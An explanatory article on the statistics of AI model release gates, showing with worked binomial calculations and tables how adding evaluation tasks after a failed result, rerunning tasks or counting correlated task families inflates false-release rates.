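# Adding Evaluation Tasks After a Failed Result: How It Inflates Error Rates and How to Prevent It

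## What a release gate decides and how it can be wrong

AI developers test a new model on a set of tasks before they release it, and some use a release gate, which is a rule that turns the evaluation result into a decision to release the model or not. Sometimes a model narrowly misses its gate, and the team adds tasks to the evaluation and judges the old and new results together. If only failures lead to more testing, developers release unsafe models more often than the stated error rate implies. Statisticians call the general problem optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. They have studied it since the 1940s, first for factory inspection and later for clinical trials.

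In a typical case, a gate requires evidence that a model fails fewer than 10% of tasks of a certain kind. The team runs 29 tasks, and the rule allows release only if the model passes all of them. It fails one. Someone points out that one in 29 is 3.4%, well under 10%, and proposes 17 more tasks. The model passes all 17, so the pooled result is one failure in 46. The standard calculation for 46 tasks gives an error rate of 4.8%, within the gate's 5% limit, and the team releases the model.

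The numbers come from the aerospace industry, which uses them to qualify people who look for cracks in hardware. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, describes the practice. An inspector must show, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90%. Finding 29 cracks out of 29 is enough. An inspector who misses one may get 17 more chances, and passes by finding 45 out of 46 in total.

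The proposal makes the gate more likely to release a bad model because the team runs the 17 new tasks only after a failure. A model can be released either by passing the first 29 tasks or by failing one of them and then passing the other 17. The chances of these two outcomes add up, so a model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% is released about 7.2% of the time. More data normally means less error, and the gate would have been better than the 29-task version if the team had settled on 46 tasks from the start and allowed one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 92% of the time instead of 75%, while a model at 10% would pass about as rarely as before. The new tasks do help distinguish the two models, since a model at 1% passes all 17 of them 84% of the time and a model at 10% does so only 17% of the time.

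### Two ways to be wrong

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) treats the release gate as a design problem with two possible errors. The gate can clear a model that violates the requirement, which is a false release, or reject a model that meets it, which is a false block. A stricter gate makes false releases rarer but false blocks more common. The error limit, α, is the highest probability of a false release that the team accepts when it designs the gate, here 5%.

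That 5% is the chance that a bad model passes the gate, which can be very different from the share of released models that are bad. Pollanen shows that when good candidates are rare, even a small false-release rate can fill the released set with bad models. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have a true failure rate of exactly 10% and the other ten have a rate of 1%. The 29-task gate releases on average about four of the 90 and seven or eight of the ten, so more than a third of the released models do not meet the requirement, even though the gate has stayed within its error limit.

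Real release decisions rarely depend on one number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations alongside outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release. Requests for more data are also a normal part of oversight. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee twice formally requested the delay of a model and many other times asked for information or more data before final review. Such a request counts as a second attempt at a failed test only if a failed test prompted it and the new data could reverse the outcome. A gate with a single test is therefore a simplification, but it isolates the part of the decision where the number of failures determines the outcome.

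### Tasks, runs and what the count stands for

A task is one question or problem in an evaluation, and a run is one attempt at it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government-backed evaluation bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls these "test items" and "trials." The difference matters for the arithmetic because running one task 29 times shows how reliably the model handles that task but little about how it handles any other.

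Published results do not always make clear whether they count tasks or attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results from several developers. The OpenAI figure concerned repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in a calculation that assumes independent trials.

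The task population is all the tasks the team wants to draw a conclusion about, and the 29 tasks are a sample from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations. The target quantity is what the evaluation is supposed to estimate. In the running example, it is the failure rate over the whole task population.

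Even if tasks in the population vary greatly in difficulty, the chance that the model fails a randomly drawn task equals its failure rate over the population. Each draw must also leave that chance unchanged for the next. In ASTM's example, drawing an ace from a deck of cards and keeping it out lowers the chance that the next card is an ace from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51. This effect is negligible in a pool of thousands of tasks but not in a pool of 60.

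A gate can also be wrong because failures are miscounted. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the evaluation of a language model as a test of whether its true failure rate is at or above a limit, and analyzes how mistakes by the judge that scores the answers affect that test. The observed failure rate is the share of all answers that are either failures the judge catches or good answers it wrongly marks as failures. If the judge misses half the failures and raises no false alarms, a model that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 5% of the time and would pass the 29-task gate 22.6% of the time. The running example assumes accurate scoring.

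### The 29-task plan

The model's true failure rate must be below 10%. Under the fixed plan, which sets the number of tasks in advance and analyzes the results once, the team draws 29 tasks at random, runs the model once on each, and releases it if it fails none. This is zero-failure testing, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as a well-established technique typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering.

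A model at exactly 10% does not meet the requirement, and among the models that miss it, it has the best chance of slipping through. It passes any one task with probability 0.9 and all 29 with probability

0.9²⁹ = 0.047, or 4.7%.

That is the plan's false-release rate, just inside the 5% limit. With 28 tasks it would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number of tasks that meets the limit. The same result can be expressed as a confidence bound. Pollanen gives the upper confidence bound on a rate after zero events in N trials as 1 − ε^(1/N), where ε is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. With N = 29 and ε = 0.05 the bound is 9.8%, so a run with no failures supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%.

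The p-value expresses the same comparison for any result. It is the probability that a model at exactly 10% would do at least as well as the tested model did, and the gate releases when the p-value is 5% or less. For zero failures it is 4.7%. For one failure it is the chance of zero failures plus the chance of exactly one:

0.9²⁹ + 29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸ = 4.7% + 15.2% = 19.9%.

One failure in 29 tasks therefore blocks release by a wide margin, even though the observed failure rate of 3.4% looks low. The 19.9% is the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 10% would fail at most one task, not the probability that this model is unsafe. A blocked result means that the evidence falls short of the standard. This result hardly separates good models from bad ones, because a model with a 1% failure rate fails exactly one of 29 tasks 21.9% of the time, and a model with a 10% rate does so 15.2%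 of the time.

Power is the probability that the gate releases a model that meets the requirement. It depends on how good the model is. Koshti (2017) calls it the "probability of passing demonstration" in *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*, a paper on NASA's version of the 29-crack test.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 29 tasks | Chance of an error |
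|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.1% | 2.9% (false block) |
| 1% | 74.7% | 25.3% (false block) |
| 2% | 55.7% | 44.3% (false block) |
| 5% | 22.6% | 77.4% (false block) |
| 10% | 4.7% | 4.7% (false release) |
| 15% | 0.9% | 0.9% (false release) |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% (false release) |

Under this plan, a model that fails half as often as the requirement permits has less than a one-in-four chance of release, so a team that thinks its model was wrongly blocked will often be right. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of tasks. A team that did so here would know before the first run that the plan often blocks models that meet the requirement.

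### The error rate belongs to the whole procedure

The 4.7% figure applies to the complete procedure of running 29 tasks, releasing if there are no failures, and not releasing otherwise. Changing what happens after a failure changes the figure, even for evaluations in which no failure occurs.

Suppose two teams' models both pass 29 out of 29 tasks. The first team would have blocked release after a single failure, while the second would have added 17 tasks and pooled the results. The first team's gate has a false-release rate of 4.7%, and the second team's gate has a higher one, even though that team never used its extra chance. This is because an error rate measures how often a rule goes wrong across all the results that could have come up, and the second team's rule can release a bad model after a failure. Bayesian statisticians dispute that unused options should affect how anyone interprets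 the data in hand, but they do not dispute the arithmetic of the error rate.

The effect can occur without new tasks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives an example from bioequivalence testing, which checks whether two versions of a drug act alike in the body. The example uses two statistical tests that each keep the rate of false approval near 5%. Using the second whenever the first fails to show equivalence raises the rate to 5.87%, which exceeds the 5% limit even though each test is valid on its own. The increase is modest, and in general two such tests cannot push the rate above the sum of their separate rates, about 10%.

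For a count of failures, the procedure matters because it determines the sample size. *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, a NASA paper on crack detection by Generazio, lists four conditions for using the binomial distribution, the formula behind all the figures above. The first is that the number of samples is fixed. The 4.8% for one failure in 46 therefore applies only if the team would have run 46 tasks whatever the first 29 had shown. Generazio also cautions against simply adding samples to an existing set, and recommends inspecting the entire enlarged set before analysing it. Pollanen similarly warns that, in release gates, re-checking a fixed-sample bound as data accumulate does not produce a guarantee that holds at every check.

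To state an error rate, a team needs a stopping rule, which sets when data collection ends. The fixed plan's rule is to stop at 29. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists other rules for model evaluation, such as stopping once performance is confidently above or below a set threshold, or stopping early when a useful result has become unlikely. Such rules can be sound if the calculation accounts for them. A team that has written nothing down also follows a stopping rule, but nobody can compute its error rate without knowing how many extensions it would have allowed.

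This is why guidance on evaluations covers the plan as well as the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration (agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data) best practice. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, evaluators explain how they handled optional stopping and which analyses they specified beforehand.

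### When a failure is a demonstrated capability

So far a failure has meant that the model did a task badly, but in many safety evaluations it means that the model completed the task. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers' policies describe levels of dangerous capability and compare evaluation results with them. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, completing the task is the worrying outcome, so it counts as a failure for the gate. The formula is the same whichever outcome is called a failure. ASTM, for example, calls finding a crack a "success", even though a crack is undesirable. If a model completes none of 29 randomly drawn attack tasks, the conclusion is that its completion rate is below 10%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the chance of a false release is the same 4.7% as before.

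For serious harms, 10% is usually far too lax. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that keeping false certification under 5% at a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful output. This is the calculation above with 0.99 in place of 0.9. Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on how the testers try to draw the behaviour out and how they score it, as well as on the model. Weak prompting can produce a clean result from a model capable of the behaviour.

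A gate may also require that the model be unable to do something at all, in which case it cannot tolerate the occasional failure that a gate on a rate could accept in a large enough sample. Kaur weighs a reproduced harmful output by the chance that the finding is a false positive. If that chance is 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. When the behaviour is rare, clean results on further tasks barely reduce those odds, because a model with the capability would usually produce them too.

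## How adding tasks after a failure raises the false-release rate

An extension, meaning tasks added after the team has seen a result, gives the model a second route to release. The chances of the two routes add:

P(false release) = P(pass first) + P(fail first, pass later).

Both terms apply to a model that does not meet the requirement, which in the running example means a true failure rate of exactly 10%. The second term cannot be negative, so extending after failures can only raise the false-release rate. If the first test uses the whole error limit, any extension that could end in release pushes the false-release rate over that limit, even if the new tasks are excellent and come from the same population as the old ones. Tasks of a different kind add a further problem. The 29-task plan uses 4.7 of its 5 percentage points, which leaves only 0.3 for false releases after a failed first test.

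### Working through the example

The 17 added tasks in the running example take the team from one fixed plan to another. For each number of failures that a team is willing to allow, there is a smallest number of tasks at which a model with a 10% failure rate passes less than 5% of the time. It is 29 tasks for no failures, 46 for one, 61 for two and 76 for three. The calculation for 61 tasks adds the chances of zero, one and two failures:

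0.9⁶¹ + 61 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶⁰ + 1,830 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁹ = 0.16% + 1.10% + 3.65% = 4.91%.

The number 1,830 is how many ways exactly two of the 61 tasks can fail. A team can use any of these four plans and stay within its error limit if it picks one before the first run and sticks to it.

Now suppose the team starts with 29 tasks and moves to the next plan each time the result blocks release. To get through on the first extension, a model must fail exactly one of the first 29 tasks and none of the next 17. If it fails two or more of the first 29, a perfect score on the new tasks does not help, because the 46-task plan allows only one failure. The extension therefore adds

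(29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸) × 0.9¹⁷ = 15.2% × 16.7% = 2.5%,

and the false-release rate rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

The next extension adds 15 tasks and allows two failures. A model gets through here if it has exactly two failures after 46 tasks and then passes all 15 new ones. The two failures can both fall in the first 29 tasks, which can happen in 406 ways, or one can fall in the first 29 and one in the next 17, which can happen in 29 × 17 = 493 ways. They cannot both fall in the 17, because a model with a clean first 29 has already passed. That makes 899 ways in all, and the extension adds

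899 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁴ × 0.9¹⁵ = 1.8%,

for a total of 9.0%. The same kind of count for the step to 76 tasks finds 27,985 ways and adds 1.3 points, which brings the total to 10.3%. One more extension, to 89 tasks with four failures allowed, takes it to 11.5%.

| Tasks | Failures allowed | False release, plan fixed in advance | False release, reached by extending | Release of a 1% model, plan fixed in advance | Release of a 1% model, reached by extending |
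|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The standard calculation for three failures in 76 tasks gives an error rate of 4.7%, whether the team planned all 76 tasks from the start or added some after failed results. The true error rate of the team that extended three times is more than twice that. This team releases good models very slightly more often than it would under the fixed 76-task plan, and it usually needs fewer tasks because most good models pass early.

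Checking the pooled result more often would not change these figures. After one failure, the standard calculation stays above 5% until the 46th task, even if the model passes every task in between, so the team cannot release it before then. A team that recalculates after every new task up to the 76th has the same 10.3% false-release rate as a team that checks four times.

The extra risk comes mostly from models close to the requirement. A model that fails 15% of tasks passes the 29-task plan 0.9% of the time, and three extensions raise this to 1.4%. Extending makes its release about one and a half times as likely, a relative increase similar to that for models near the requirement, but release remains rare. A team mainly worried about models far worse than its limit therefore adds less risk by extending than the headline figure suggests. However, the gate's guarantee covers every model that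 misses the requirement, even narrowly.

### Pooling results or starting again

A team could also discard the failed result, run 29 new tasks and release the model if it passes those. If each attempt has a false-release rate of α and any pass counts, the chance of at least one pass in m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With α at 4.7%, a model with a 10% failure rate has a 9.2% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, 13.5% in three and 17.6% in four. After 15 attempts, the chance exceeds 50%. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016) gives the figures for independent tests with a 5% error rate: 9.75% for two tests, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten.

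Pooling old and new results raises the false-release rate less than testing on new tasks alone, because the old failures still count. A model that failed one of its first 29 tasks has to pass 17 more to make up for it, and the results at 29 and 46 tasks share most of their data. But this protection depends on the ratio of old data to new. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) show in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* that when each new batch of data is vastly larger than everything before it, successive pooled tests become almost independent, and the error rate approaches the rate for separate attempts. If a team adds 3,000 tasks to the first 29, the first 29 barely affect the pooled result, which is close to that of a fresh test.

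### How far repeated looks can go

A look is any analysis of the data so far that could lead to a decision. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe published the standard table of how the error rate grows with the number of looks. They considered an investigator who tests after every observation, at the same 5% limit each time, and stops at the first significant result. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces part of it:

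| Number of looks | True error rate, normally distributed measurements | True error rate, yes/no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The yes/no column covers tests of whether something like a coin is fair, where bias in either direction counts as evidence against fairness. The 2014 blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's*, from Statistics in Seattle, checked the column with 10,000 simulated experiments per entry and got 10.0% for 20 looks, 17.3% for 50 and 22.7% for 100. A 1974 article by McPherson put the figure for ten looks at nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. That figure agrees with the column for normally distributed measurements.

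The error rate starts lower for yes/no outcomes because many of the looks cannot produce a significant result. Even if every toss comes up heads, it takes six tosses before the evidence against a fair coin reaches the 5% level. Similarly, looks between task 29 and task 46 cannot lead to release. The number of looks can therefore be misleading when the outcome is a count of failures, and a team should work out which looks could have led to release.

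For normally distributed measurements and equal batches of data, Proschan and colleagues give an error rate of 8.3% with two looks, 10.7% with three, 12.6% with four and 14.2% with five. The running example has somewhat lower rates for the same number of looks because it tests in only one direction and its later batches are smaller than the first.

If a team keeps adding tasks and applies the same 5% limit to the pooled result each time, a model with a failure rate of exactly 10% will eventually pass, so the false-release rate climbs towards 100%. Suppose the team checks only when the total number of tasks has grown a hundredfold since the last check. The old results then make up 1% of the data, so the model has close to a new 5% chance of passing each time. The chance of failing all k checks is about 0.95ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Adding checks in between can only make release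 more likely.

The law of the iterated logarithm explains this. It applies to the number of failures after n tasks, minus the number expected at a 10% failure rate, divided by the standard deviation. At any one moment this value is usually between −2 and 2, but its largest swings grow like √(2 ln ln n), which has no upper limit, so they eventually cross any fixed line. The growth is very slow. The formula gives only 2.3 for a million tasks, and in the figures from Proschan and colleagues the error rate after 1,000 equally spaced looks is still only 53%.

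If testing can continue indefinitely, a model exactly at the limit or better is certain to be released eventually. If a model fails 15% of tasks, its observed failure rate settles near 15% and each further batch is less likely to produce a pass, so its total chance of release levels off well below 100%. Endless testing at a fixed limit can therefore still help identify clearly bad models, but it offers no protection against releasing a borderline one.

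### One extension of any size

A team is more likely to extend once, by an amount it chooses after seeing the first result, than a thousand times. Ludbrook describes an argument for such an extension in laboratory research. Investigators estimate their sample size in advance from earlier data that are unreliable or too few, and the result narrowly misses significance. They use their new data to better estimate how many observations they need, collect that many, and analyze everything together. He calls this "not unreasonable" and reports the argument that the final analysis needs no correction.

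The identity at the start of this section shows that it does need one if the investigators would have stopped after a significant first result. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger worked out in 1995 how bad the problem can get. They allowed the investigator one extension of any size, with the original limit applied to the pooled data, and found that the error rate can be as high as

α + exp(−z²/2)/4,

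where z is the score that a result must reach to pass, measured in standard deviations. For a 5% limit z is 1.645. The maximum is 11.5% for a limit of 5%, 6.2% for 2.5% and 2.7% for 1%, as Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, report.

The formula comes from asking, for every possible first result, which extension gives a borderline model the best chance of passing. Let T be the score on the first set of data, with higher scores better. Graf and colleagues set out three cases:

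- If T is above z, the model passes at once. This happens with probability α.
- If T is below zero, the first data count against the model, and the best choice is an extension so large that it swamps them. The model then passes with probability α. Since T is below zero half the time, this case contributes α/2.
- If T lies between zero and z, the best extension gives the model a chance of 1 − Φ(√(z² − T²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is close to 50% for a result just short of the limit and falls to α for a result at zero.

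We can compute the last case's contribution by plotting T on one axis and the score on the new data alone on the other. A borderline model passes in this case when T is between zero and z, the other score is positive, and the point falls outside a circle of radius z centered at the origin. The region outside the circle where both scores are positive has probability exp(−z²/2)/4. From this we subtract the part where T is above z, which has probability α/2. The total across all cases is α + α/2 + exp(−z²/2)/4 − α/2, which simplifies to α + exp(−z²/2)/4.

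The false-release rate for the 29-task gate is almost the same as the formula's, even though the gate's outcomes are counts and the formula assumes normally distributed scores. The first 29 tasks contribute 4.7 percentage points. After exactly one failure, the extension most likely to produce a pass is 17 more tasks, which contributes 2.5 points. After two or more failures, which happen 80.1% of the time, the team can add so many tasks that the old results barely matter, giving the model close to a 5% chance of passing. This adds 4.0 points, for a total of about 11.2%.

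Graf and colleagues stress that no real trial reaches the maximum, because it requires the worst possible choice after every possible first result, and some of those choices call for unlimited data. They advise against using it as a routine correction, which would be far too strict. It is still useful as a bound, because it shows that a team that extends once, by any amount and for any reason, at worst roughly doubles its false-release rate, provided it really would not have extended again. The extension from 29 to 46 tasks produces a little over a third of the maximum possible increase.

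### The reported failure rate

Extending only after failures also distorts the failure rate that the team reports. With a fixed number of tasks, the observed rate is correct on average. Now suppose the team stops at 29 tasks if there are no failures, and otherwise adds 17 and reports the rate over all 46. A model with a true failure rate of 1% averages 0.29 failures in the first 29 tasks. It triggers the extension 25.3% of the time, and the extension then adds 0.17 failures on average. A clean first result counts as zero whatever the number of tasks, so the average reported rate is

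(0.29 + 0.253 × 0.17) / 46 = 0.72%.

That is more than a quarter below the true rate. The error is much smaller for a model with a 10% failure rate, where the average is 9.8%, because such a model rarely has a clean first result.

The bias arises because the team adds tasks only after an unlucky run, which dilutes the failures. The team lets a lucky run of 29 passes stand, although further tasks would often have turned up a failure. Proschan and colleagues prove more generally that when a clinical trial stops as soon as the treatment looks good enough, the usual estimate overstates the treatment's effect on average.

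The size and direction of the bias depend on when the team stops adding tasks. If the team adds tasks after exactly one failure but stops after two or more, the average reported failure rate is 0.80% for the 1% model and 10.4%, slightly too high, for the 10% model. One failure in 29 is an unusually good result for the 10% model, and the added tasks tend to bring its rate back towards 10%. For both models, the failure rate on the first 29 tasks remains correct on average, so reporting the two batches separately preserves information lost in the pooled rate.

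### Do small extensions after near misses matter?

Most of the evidence on how researchers extend their studies comes from psychology and biology, where they often add participants or animals to a study that has just missed significance. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn criticized the practice in *False-positive psychology* (2011). Tyler's *On the Power and Legitimacy of Follow-Up Testing* (2022) recounts that they simulated studies with no real effect, starting with 10 or 20 observations, and found that adding more tended to raise the false-positive rate. They recommended at least 20 observations per condition. Szucs explains that a larger starting sample slows the rise in errors but does not prevent it.

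*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) reports the simulation closest to the running example. Motulsky compared two groups of five drawn from the same population, and repeated this 10,000 times. Whenever the difference was not significant, he added five more to each group, up to twice. About 13% of the experiments reached significance at some point, compared with 5% when he tested each experiment only once, with 15 in each group. The longest extended experiments also had 15 in each group, so the increase came from stopping early when the result was significant. Szucs used smaller steps, starting with six participants and testing again after each new one. The error rate passed 10% at ten participants and 15% at 16.

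Reinagel (2023) argues in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* that demonstrations like these can exaggerate the harm, because real researchers don't keep going however bad the results look. In her first simulation, an extreme case, laboratories compare two groups of eight with no true difference between them and add four to each group whenever the result is not significant, up to 1,000. Out of 10,000 such experiments, 495 (5%) gave a false positive at the first test and 4,262 (43%) had done so by the end. But more than half of the simulated laboratories had tested 1,000 animals before they gave up, and three quarters had at some point collected more data after a p-value above 0.9. Reinagel says she has never met an experimental biologist who would do that.

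In her second simulation, the laboratories add data only if the p-value is between 5% and 10%, and they stop at 32 per group. The false-positive rate is then 6.25%. She gives a simple reason why it stays low. Experiments above the 10% cutoff end immediately, so they can never become false positives. Of those between 5% and 10%, no more than about half should cross the line, because new data with no real effect tend to pull the result back towards zero. If w is the width of the window as a multiple of α, this suggests a limit of

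α(1 + w/2),

or 7.5% for her window. Her simulations stayed below it. The increase was larger when the laboratories added data in smaller steps, which gave them more chances to stop on a good result.

She also finds that the limited extension has benefits. When there was a real difference of one standard deviation, it raised the chance of detecting the difference from 46% to 58%. A fixed experiment with nine per group and the same false-positive rate would have had a 56% chance. In another simulation, where only 10% of experiments had a real effect and the significance limit was 1%, the extension raised the share of positive results that were true from 70% to 73%. So extending near misses can help if the aim is for most published findings to be correct.

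One obstacle to applying this to the release gate is that the gate has no near misses in her sense. With 29 tasks, the closest result to a pass is one failure, which has a p-value of 19.9%, twice her cutoff. One failure too many also misses the cutoff in the other fixed plans, with p-values of 14.8% for 46 tasks, 12.9% for 61 and 11.2% for 76. A team that followed her rule would not extend after any of these results. Extending to 46 tasks is a looser practice than the one she defends, so its effect is larger, an increase of 2.5 points compared with her 1.25.

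To test her argument about the share of correct results, suppose 1,000 candidate models come up for release, of which 200 have a failure rate of 10% and 800 have a rate of 1%. The table shows how many models each gate would release on average, where "unsafe" models are those with the 10% failure rate.

| Gate | Unsafe models released | Good models released | Unsafe share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
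| 29 tasks, no failures | 9.4 | 598 | 1.6% |
| 29 tasks, extended to 46 after one failure | 14.5 | 745 | 1.9% |
| 46 tasks fixed in advance, one failure allowed | 9.6 | 738 | 1.3% |

The extension releases many more good models but makes the released set slightly worse. The fixed 46-task plan releases nearly as many good models and makes the released set better.

If the 800 good models instead have a failure rate of 5%, the unsafe share is 5.0% with the 29-task plan and 4.7% with the extension, so the extension improves the released set, as Reinagel would predict. An extension lowers the unsafe share when the models that pass after it are a better mix than those that pass at first. A 1% model is about 16 times as likely as a 10% model to pass the first 29 tasks, but only about seven times as likely to fail one of them and then pass the next 17. For a 5% model, the corresponding ratios are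 4.8 and 5.7. Extending therefore lowers the unsafe share when the first test is weak and raises it when the first test separates good models from bad ones well. Reinagel's simulations show the same pattern. Extending improved the share of correct results when the original experiments were small and the limit strict, and reduced it in some better-powered experiments.

The fixed 46-task plan still does best in this second case, with an unsafe share of 3.6%. Its disadvantage is that it runs 46 tasks on every model, while the extended gate averages 32.5 in the example with 1% models. This difference is a reasonable argument for testing in steps when each task is expensive. A staged plan, which sets in advance when results will be checked and the limits for each check, can save tasks without exceeding the error limit.

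The extension raises the number of unsafe releases from 9.4 to 14.5 in both examples, including the one where their share of all releases falls. A falling share may be enough for a scientific field that wants most of its published results to be true. It is less reassuring for a release gate if each unsafe release can do serious harm, because the additional good releases don't reduce that harm. Reinagel similarly accepts openly reported extensions in lower-stakes research, but says that unplanned extension "is not OK" in a strictly confirmatory study. She gives a clinical trial that determines whether a drug should be approved as an example of a high-stakes decision, and a release gate belongs in the same category. The modest error rates she reports also depend on researchers following a definite rule.

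Tyler defends small follow-ups more strongly, provided researchers correct the significance limit. His example is a study of ten cases with a p-value of 6%. If there is no real effect, an 11th case will most likely make the result worse. The 11th case would need a p-value of about 0.000004 to bring the pooled result below a corrected limit of 2.5%. He concludes that a successful follow-up is strong evidence of a real effect, and that adding cases to a near miss is legitimate.

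Few follow-ups of this kind would succeed by chance, but tightening only the second test is not enough. A researcher who would have accepted a p-value of 4% in the first test has already used the whole 5% there, and even a very strict second test adds something to it. In the running example, a pooled limit of 2.5% would require no more than one failure in 54 tasks, so all 25 added tasks would have to pass. The false-release rate would then be 5.8%, which is lower than the 7.2% without the stricter limit but still above 5%. After one failure in the first 29 tasks, an extension would need at least 38 tasks, all passed, to fit within the 0.3 percentage points that the 29-task plan leaves unused. To allow a shorter extension, the team would have to make the first test stricter before seeing its result.

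## When the added tasks differ from the original ones

The calculations so far assume that every added task is a random draw from the same population as the first 29. After a blocked result, a team could instead rerun the same tasks or add tasks of a new kind. Reruns reduce uncertainty about how the model does on tasks it has already tried, while more tasks from the same population also reduce uncertainty about how it does on tasks it has not tried. Tasks of a new kind change what the evaluation measures, so an unchanged model can go from blocked to released even if chance plays no part.

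### More runs of the same tasks

The uncertainty in an average score has two sources, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some tasks are harder than others, so the average depends on which ones the team happened to draw. The model is also inconsistent, and can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. With n tasks and r independent runs of each, the variance of the average is

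(B + W/r) / n,

where B is the variance in failure probability between tasks and W is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs shrink only the W term, while more tasks shrink both.

For a model with a 10% failure rate, B and W add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. B's share of this total is the intraclass correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, the model has the same 10% chance of failing each task. If ρ is 1, it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest.

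Suppose ρ is 0.5. Running 29 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Running each of them ten times lowers it to 4.1 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.9. Running 290 different tasks once each also takes 290 runs, but lowers the standard error to 1.8 points.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. The correlation was 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work. The ClawsBench confidence intervals therefore treat the task, not the run, as the independent unit.

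Counting runs as tasks makes a result look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave 2.5 points.

The same mistake is costly at a release gate. Suppose a model fails one of its first 29 tasks, and the team then reruns 17 of the 28 tasks it passed and reports one failure in 46. A model with a 10% failure rate fails a task it has already passed once with probability 0.1 × (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, that is 5%, so it passes all 17 reruns 41.8% of the time. The false-release rate is

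4.7% + 15.2% × 41.8% = 11.1%,

compared with 7.2% for 17 new tasks. If ρ is 1, the reruns are certain to pass, and the rate is 19.9%.

Reruns can still be useful, because averaging several runs removes much of the noise in a model's score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software tasks, and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, inconsistency between runs usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Reruns would therefore help more with a gate that requires a new model to be no worse than its predecessor than with one that sets an absolute limit.

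They are also enough when the team cares only about the tasks in the set. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public. NIST calls performance on the set itself "benchmark accuracy" and performance across similar questions "generalized accuracy". It compared methods for estimating both, using 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not across similar questions. According to NIST, the common standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

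A release gate usually concerns tasks the model will be given after release, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure. A team with a fixed budget should therefore add more tasks before adding more runs per task. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which task difficulty varies much more than the model's consistency. With 400 runs in total, using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with 40 runs each.

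### Tasks that come in families

New tasks are often variations on a theme, such as one template with different names and numbers. A model that passes one task in such a family is more likely to pass the others. If each family has m tasks and the correlation between tasks in the same family is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur applies this to safety tests and calculates a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, and 3.4 for families of 25. In the second case, 100 tasks carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

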